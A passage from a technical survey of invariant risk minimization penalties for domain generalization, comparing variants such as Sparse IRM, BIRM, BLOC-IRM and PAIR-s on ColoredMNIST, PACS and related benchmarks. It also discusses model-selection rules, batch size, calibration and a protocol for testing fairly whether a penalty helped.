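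| Method | Photographs and digits (%) | Ten-class ColoredMNIST (%) | Training time relative to ERM, first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9 | 28.3 | 1.00 |
| IRMv1 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 1.00 |
| Sparse IRM | 57.3 | 65.2 | 1.23 |
| Sparse last layer | 62.4 | 63.0 | 1.04 |
| Oracle | 77.9 | 71.4 | 0.99 |

In this independent test, Sparse IRM again improved on IRMv1, but by 4 to 6 points, compared with the 8 to 13 that Zhou and colleagues found in similar experiments. Du and Banerjee removed only 12% of the weights, which may explain some of the difference. On the ten-class task, their Sparse IRM network reached 92.2% training accuracy, against 73.1% for the oracle, so it had memorized many labels, but it still did better than IRMv1 at test time. This is further evidence that sparsity helps in some way other than by preventing memorization.

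### Extrapolating the penalty

Training environments that are too similar also weaken the penalty, and Yoshida and Slavakis address this by imitating more extreme environments. A weighted sum of the environments' risks is the risk in a mixture of those environments if the weights add up to one. If a weight is negative, the mixture lies outside the range of the training data. On ColoredMNIST, twice the first environment minus the second gives an environment where colour matches the label $2\times80\%-90\%=70\%$ of the time.

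The IRMv1 penalty cannot be combined in this way, because it averages the gradient over examples and then squares it. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's gradient before averaging. The result, $J_e$, is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty and can be extrapolated. They propose a *maximum* penalty, which uses the worst environment within a chosen distance of the training data, and a *variance* penalty, which adds up the $J_e$ and penalizes their differences.

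For ColoredMNIST, the idealized values are:

| Model | IRMv1 penalty | $J_e$, first environment | $J_e$, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Colour only | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Constant prediction of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorized, margin of 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |

Extrapolation widens the difference between colour and shape. In the imagined 70% environment, $J$ is 0.70 for the colour model and still 0.23 for the shape model. But the shape model's penalty is no longer zero, while the constant and memorizing models have penalties at or near zero. The new penalty therefore makes similar environments more informative, but a model can still keep it low by memorizing, and it adds an incentive to shrink the outputs.

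The evidence is clearest in the regression with ten coefficients. For two fairly similar environments, the maximum version reduced the average squared error in the spurious coefficients from 0.46 to 0.21. When the environments were even more similar, the error fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

Yoshida and Slavakis also tested the penalties on a ResNet-18, where the variance version was more reliable. They suggest that the maximum version is unstable in large networks because the worst environment keeps changing. Their experiments included BIRM, which makes them an independent test of that method as well. Besides ColoredMNIST and PACS, they used a coloured version of FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs:

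| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1, variance version | BIRM | BIRM, variance version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| Coloured FashionMNIST | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| Average | 48.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

BIRM beats IRMv1 by one to two points on the two coloured datasets, and by 0.6 points on average. These runs used the full datasets, so a small gain is consistent with the original results for 50,000 images, but they do not test the claim that BIRM helps most when data is scarce. On PACS and VLCS, which have no planted shortcut, neither BIRM nor extrapolation clearly improves on ERM.

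The 3.4-point gain from extrapolating IRMv1 on ColoredMNIST is probably somewhat overstated. The penalty weight was the same for all methods, but each extrapolated version had an additional setting with ten candidate values, and Yoshida and Slavakis selected models for the coloured datasets using data from the test environment.

### Inferring which variables are invariant

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bayesian invariant prediction, which has a similar name to BIRM but solves a different problem. It infers which measured input variables have an invariant relation to the outcome. Its posterior is over sets of variables, whereas BIRM's is over classifier weights. Bayesian invariant prediction uses no penalty and learns no representation.

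A list $z$ of zeros and ones marks the variables in a candidate set. The posterior probability of that set is proportional to

$$p(z)\ \prod_e\ \prod_{(x,y)\in D_e}\frac{g(y\mid x_z)}{p_e(y\mid x_z)},$$

where $p(z)$ is the prior, $D_e$ contains the examples from environment $e$, and $x_z$ contains the values of the chosen variables. Here $p_e$ is the relation between the chosen variables and the outcome in environment $e$, and $g$ is the same relation in the pooled data. If the relation is the same everywhere, every ratio is one. Otherwise the pooled relation fits worse than the separate ones, and the product shrinks with every example.

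Suppose that colour and shape in ColoredMNIST were two measured variables. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and 85% in the pooled data. With 100 examples from each environment, the product for colour alone is typically about 0.14, and with 1,000 it is about two in a billion. The product for shape stays at one if the relations are known exactly.

The empty set also has a product of one here because the two labels are equally common in both environments. This is the counterpart of collapse to a constant prediction. The proof that the posterior concentrates on the true set assumes that no other set is invariant.

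An exact calculation has to cover $2^p$ sets for $p$ variables, so Wu and colleagues also provide a variational version that learns a separate probability of inclusion for each variable. On a gene-perturbation dataset with 6,179 variables, this version identified more true effects than earlier methods did.

The method suits data whose columns already have a meaning, such as gene activity or clinical measurements. It is not useful on raw image pixels, because no single pixel represents the shape of a digit. A network would first have to learn features that separate shape from colour.

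## Selecting a model and judging whether the penalty helped

A search over penalty weights, warm-up lengths and random seeds produces dozens of trained models, and there is usually no labelled data from the environment where the chosen model will be used. Machine learning practitioners ordinarily keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. With an invariance penalty, this can select a model that relies on the correlations the penalty was meant to discourage.

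### Why validation accuracy favours the shortcut

A colour-only model is right on 85% of held-out images from the two ColoredMNIST training environments, and a shape-only model on at most 75%. Choosing by validation accuracy therefore favours the colour-only model by at least ten points, and a larger validation set makes that choice more certain.

DomainBed shows the consequences. For each method it tries 20 random settings, and for IRMv1 it draws the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. About 38% of such draws fall below 19, the weight at which shape overtakes colour in the idealized objective. A search therefore almost always includes several models that the penalty has barely affected, and these have the best validation accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the following accuracies, in percent with standard errors, on the environment with reversed colours:

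| Data used for selection | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 10.2 ± 0.0 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 23.1 ± 10.7 | 10.1 ± 0.0 |
| Held-out examples from the test environment | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 55.2 ± 4.0 |

The first and last rows come from the same searches, so the selection rule alone changes IRMv1's score by 48 points.

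Selecting by test accuracy overstates how well a method works for two reasons. First, it uses test labels to find settings that cope when the relationship between colour and label reverses, which the method was supposed to do without them. Even ERM, which cannot detect the reversal, gains 19 points this way. Second, it favours lucky runs. If 20 settings are equally good on average but single runs vary with a standard deviation of six points, as on the tumour images, the best of 20 runs will be about 11 points above the mean.

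### What each selection rule assumes

*Training-environment validation* sets aside part of each training environment (20% in DomainBed), pools these examples and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This relies on the test data resembling the training data, but people add an invariance penalty because they doubt that it will.

*Leave-one-environment-out validation* tests each choice of settings by training one model per training environment, leaving that environment out and testing the model on it. The settings with the best average result are then used to train a final model on all the training environments. This method assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from one population of environments, which is more plausible for hospitals than for ColoredMNIST.

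The rule fails when there are only two training environments. Each model is trained on a single environment, so V-REx has no variance to penalize and the comparison cannot help choose the penalty weight. Colour also still predicts the label in the held-out environment, where it matches the label 80% or 90% of the time.

The rule can even favour models that have learned nothing. When DomainBed tests on the 90% environment, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. A colour model trained on either one scores 10% or 20% on the other, so a constant prediction scores higher, at 50%. ERM's test accuracy was 50.0% under this rule, compared with 71.7% under training-environment validation. Something similar may explain IRMv1's 23.1% in the table, because that mean and its large standard error would fit two repetitions at about 10% and one at about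 49%.

A variant that takes less compute keeps one fixed environment for validation, like the fourth hospital in the tumour data. Its usefulness depends on how closely the shift to that environment resembles the shift to the next environment.

*Test-environment validation* assumes access to labelled examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods. They report its results separately and allow only one evaluation per setting, at the last training step. Someone who had such labels might do better to refit the last layer on them.

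Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing settings on a different dataset, but useful penalty weights differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a weight chosen on one may not suit another. The simplest rule is to pick the model with the highest validation accuracy. Better features can make this rule more dependable, since validation accuracy predicted test accuracy more closely on frozen Bonsai features than after an ERM warm-up.

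### How the penalties compare with tuned ERM

The 2021 version of DomainBed extended the comparison to 14 algorithms, including V-REx, and trained 58,000 models on seven datasets. The table gives average accuracy over all seven. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, had the highest average under every rule:

| Method | Training-environment validation (%) | Leave one environment out (%) | Test-environment validation (%) |
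|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRMv1 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point. Their table has an exception, as CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points under the second rule, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 improved ERM by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm did.

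Under training-environment validation, most of the gap between the penalties and ERM comes from one dataset, DomainNet, which contains images in six styles. IRMv1 scored 33.9% on it and V-REx 33.6%, against 40.9% for ERM. Averaged over the other datasets, all three methods score between 70.6% and 71.0%.

That near-tie is partly due to how the methods were compared. With a weight close to zero, a penalty method is nearly the same as ERM, and training-environment validation tends to select such weights whenever the penalty lowers training accuracy. A user who tunes this way should therefore not expect a penalty to help, though the result does not rule out that some setting of the penalty would. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few.

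The finding still influences research in 2026. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites it as the motivation for a similar test of methods that combine several kinds of input. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites later work by Teterwak and colleagues that substantially strengthened the ERM baseline through better pretraining and optimization. New methods also still use the protocol. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) selects models by training-environment validation on five of DomainBed's datasets, leaving out the two based on MNIST.

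The 2025 comparisons by Yoshida and Slavakis and by Bai and colleagues are consistent with this. The penalties alone brought large gains on ColoredMNIST but little or none on photographs. Both groups chose their ColoredMNIST settings using data from outside the training environments.

Published baselines are another source of error. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares published and reproduced results on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. The published averages were 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM, which adds an information-bottleneck penalty. When the same team ran both methods, ERM scored 49.0% and IB-ERM 50.3%, which cut IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3.

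### Selecting by loss and penalty together

If accuracy alone favours the shortcut, the penalty could count in the selection as well as in training. Chen and colleagues propose this in PAIR-s, the companion to their Pareto optimizer. It gives each model a score

$$s=\frac{\sum_i p_iL_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where the $L_i$ are the ordinary loss and the penalties and the $p_i$ are the user's preferences. A lower total is better. (The published pseudocode picks the highest score, which makes sense only if the losses carry a minus sign.) The selection has four steps:

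1. In each run, keep only the last few checkpoints, so that models which have not yet converged drop out.
2. Calculate the score of each remaining checkpoint and keep the best one per run.
3. Discard the runs whose validation accuracy is below the midpoint between the lowest and the highest.
4. Choose the run with the best score among the rest.

To set the preferences, Chen and colleagues took the ratio of loss to penalty from earlier runs and multiplied it by 100. For a single penalty, the score ranks all models by the training objective at one common weight. The idealized ColoredMNIST models show how this works when the penalty's preference is 100 times that of the loss. The score is given before division by the sum of the preferences, which does not affect the ranking:

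| Model | Loss | IRMv1 penalty | Score | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.42 | 0.0075 | 1.17 | 85 |
| Shape only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 75 |
| Constant | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 50 |

Shape has the best score. It also passes the third step, because the midpoint between 50% and 85% is 67.5%. But if the search produced no constant model, the lowest accuracy would be 75% and the midpoint 80%, so the filter would remove every shape model. So whether PAIR-s selects the right model can depend on the worst run's accuracy.

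Chen and colleagues tested PAIR-s under DomainBed's search procedure. The table gives each method's percent accuracy in its worst environment. DANN trains features from which a second network cannot identify the environment.

| Method | ColoredMNIST | with PAIR-s | PACS | with PAIR-s | TerraIncognita | with PAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 9.9 | 24.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Fishr | 9.9 | 22.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
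| Group DRO | 9.9 | 13.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 10.9 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 35.6 | 38.7 |

On ColoredMNIST, PAIR-s reaches 24.2% accuracy, more than double IRMv1's but still far below the 50% expected from guessing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 58.5% by selecting on the test environment, so the search probably contained better models. Accuracy in the two other environments fell by five and eight points.

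The gains on the other datasets are mostly small. The PACS figures rely on test-environment validation. With training-environment validation, IRMv1 gained 7.3 points in its worst PACS environment, a more useful result because it required no test labels. On TerraIncognita, IRMv1 gained 1.4 points in its worst environment, but its average fell from 44.9% to 41.1%.

Noise is one likely reason for the modest gains. Chen and colleagues took the losses from a single training batch every 100 steps. In a batch of 64 images, sampling noise alone gives a shape-only model a squared gradient of about 0.004, half the penalty of a colour-only model. Penalties measured on held-out data would be safer to use, because memorization can drive the training penalty to zero.

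### Batch size can change the ranking of methods

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, found that published comparisons also depended on the batch size. The original ColoredMNIST experiment used all 50,000 images in every step, and most later work copied it. They compared this with batches of about 1,000 images. The table gives accuracy averaged over a range of test environments:

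| Method | Full batch (%) | Full batch, sharpness-aware (%) | Small batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| IRM Game | 65.7 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| BIRM | 67.9 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7 | 68.1 | 68.8 |

IRMv0 penalizes the gradient with respect to all the weights of the last layer instead of a single dummy scale. IRM Game trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their predictions. Sharpness-aware training looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. It was the best of the three remedies for large batches tested in the study.

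Small batches improved every method and reduced the gap between the best and worst from 2.5 points to 1.1. IRMv0 moved from last place to the middle. Batch size can therefore explain the differences of one or two points between penalties that are typical of papers proposing a new one.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gain from small batches to noise, which they say helps training escape poor local minima. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because they retuned the penalty weight, warm-up and learning rate for small batches but kept the original settings for full batches. The small-batch runs also made nearly 10,000 updates, compared with 500 for the full-batch runs.

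### Testing on more than one shift

In the same study, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues question the usual ColoredMNIST test, which uses a single environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. IRM Game beat Fishr there, and Fishr beat IRMv1, but the order reversed in environments where colour disagreed less than 40% of the time. They therefore tested on 19 environments, with disagreement rates from 5% to 95%, and reported the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments.

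A short calculation explains the reversal. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and $b$ its accuracy on the others. If colour disagrees at rate $\beta$, the model's accuracy is

$$(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,b,$$

which is a straight line in $\beta$. A model that leans slightly against colour has $b>a$, so it does best where colour is most misleading. The usual test rewards this, although such a model is no more invariant than one that leans slightly towards colour. The average over the 19 environments is the accuracy at $\beta=0.5$, where colour carries no information, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between $a$ and $b$.

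Judging a model requires both the average and the gap. A colour-only model averages 50% with a gap of 90 points, close to the 49.2% and 90.7 points measured for ERM. A constant predictor also averages 50% but has no gap, and a shape-only model averages 75% with no gap.

Because the relationship is linear, two test sets would give nearly as much information as 19 for this shift. A wider range matters more when the shifts are of different kinds. For instance, IRMv1's average fell from 68.3% to 65.4% when the training data also had unequal class sizes.

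### A bi-level method with one shared classifier

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also propose a new method, BLOC-IRM, which returns to the two-level form of the original IRM problem. It starts from IRM Game but ends with one classifier instead of an average of several. Each training step has three parts:

1. Starting from the shared classifier, take one gradient step for each environment that lowers the risk there.
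2. Average the resulting classifiers to get the new shared one.
3. Update the features to reduce the shared classifier's risks, plus a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that classifier.

The penalty is necessary because the average of the environments' best classifiers may not be optimal in any environment. On ColoredMNIST, averaging the two environments' best classifiers for colour gives one that is optimal in neither, but averaging changes nothing for shape because the best classifiers are the same. Replacing this penalty with V-REx's lowered average accuracy from 69.5% to 62.7%.

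Each cell gives the average accuracy in percent, followed by the gap in points. In the CelebA task, the model has to recognize smiling faces and hair colour is the shortcut:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BIRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 49.2 / 90.7 | 68.3 / 2.0 | 68.7 / 1.4 | 69.5 / 1.0 |
| ColoredObject | 41.1 / 86.4 | 64.4 / 4.2 | 65.1 / 3.3 | 66.0 / 4.1 |
| CifarMnist | 40.4 / 85.5 | 61.5 / 7.2 | 63.0 / 5.2 | 63.7 / 4.9 |
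| CelebA | 72.4 / 10.7 | 72.5 / 10.2 | 72.9 / 9.9 | 73.4 / 8.8 |
| VLCS | 63.2 / 12.4 | 62.7 / 12.7 | 63.3 / 12.1 | 63.6 / 11.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 / 14.3 | 68.9 / 15.0 | 69.3 / 15.8 | 70.3 / 14.7 |

BLOC-IRM has the highest average on every dataset, but on the three without artificially added shortcuts it beats ERM by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. On PACS and VLCS, three of the four test environments are also training environments, so those averages are weak evidence of how well it performs in new ones.

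BLOC-IRM did better on the two-bit failure case, where a solution that relies more on colour can score better under IRMv1. On a ColoredMNIST version of that case, IRMv1 averaged 76.9% accuracy with a gap of 27.7 points, worse than ERM's 83.1% and 13.8. BLOC-IRM reached 84.2% and 11.0. Its penalty tests every weight of the last layer, so it is harder to satisfy by accident than IRMv1's, which tests only one overall scale.

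### Calibration across environments

The IRM condition requires the expected label for a given model output to be the same in every environment. Accuracy does not measure this because it does not take the model's confidence into account. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in one country and 60% in another, the model is not invariant, even if its overall accuracy is the same in both.

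Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, used this to compare IRM variants. They sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the *expected calibration error* for each environment:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in a bin and $N$ is the number of predictions. A model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere can still be invariant, so they looked at the variance of this error across environments.

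To keep differences in accuracy from dominating the comparison, they stopped training at a validation accuracy chosen to bring the methods' test accuracies close together. The averages below cover Rotated MNIST (digits at different angles), PACS and VLCS. IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the features to IRMv1:

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Variance of the calibration error | Same, VLCS only |
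|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 | 66.0 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| BIRM | 75.0 | 20.2 | 12.8 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 17.0 | 33.5 |

IRMv1 has the highest accuracy but by far the least consistent calibration, which accuracy alone would not reveal. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM comes closest to the aim of IRM. IRM Game is marginally ahead of IB-IRM on consistency of calibration, but IB-IRM leads on two related measures. The order of these two is uncertain because each method was run with three seeds and the results varied widely between them. The methods were also not closely matched in accuracy, which ranged from 67.2% to 76.9% on PACS.

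Equal calibration errors do not prove invariance, because the formula does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A ColoredMNIST model that uses only colour and has 85% confidence is overconfident by five points in one training environment and underconfident by five in the other. Its calibration error is five points in both, so the variance is zero. The difference between the environments is visible in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. The model's failure is also visible in the reversed environment, where its calibration error is 75 points.

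### A protocol for a fair test

To find out whether a penalty helped on a particular task, one can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the selection rule before training and apply it to every method. Set aside examples from each training environment, and keep the test environments closed until the end.
2. Give ERM as many trials as the penalty method. Tune the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of updates for both, and count trials of the warm-up length and the penalty weight against the penalty's budget.
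3. Start both methods from the same features. If the penalty follows a warm-up or uses a frozen representation, train ERM from that point for the same number of steps. Otherwise the penalty may get the credit for better features, as it could have on the tumour images.
4. Record the weight that the search selects. A weight near zero means that the comparison was between ERM and ERM.
5. Repeat the whole search with new seeds and data splits, including the selection. If runs vary by six points, as on the tumour images, a difference of five points between two averages of ten runs can still be chance.
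6. Test on several shifts, including one where the shortcut still works, one where it is uninformative and one where it reverses. Report the average, the worst case and the signed calibration error in each environment, next to the accuracy of a constant prediction.
7. List every setting chosen with test data, including stopping points and warm-up lengths. Report those results separately, as an estimate of what the method could achieve with information that its users will not have.
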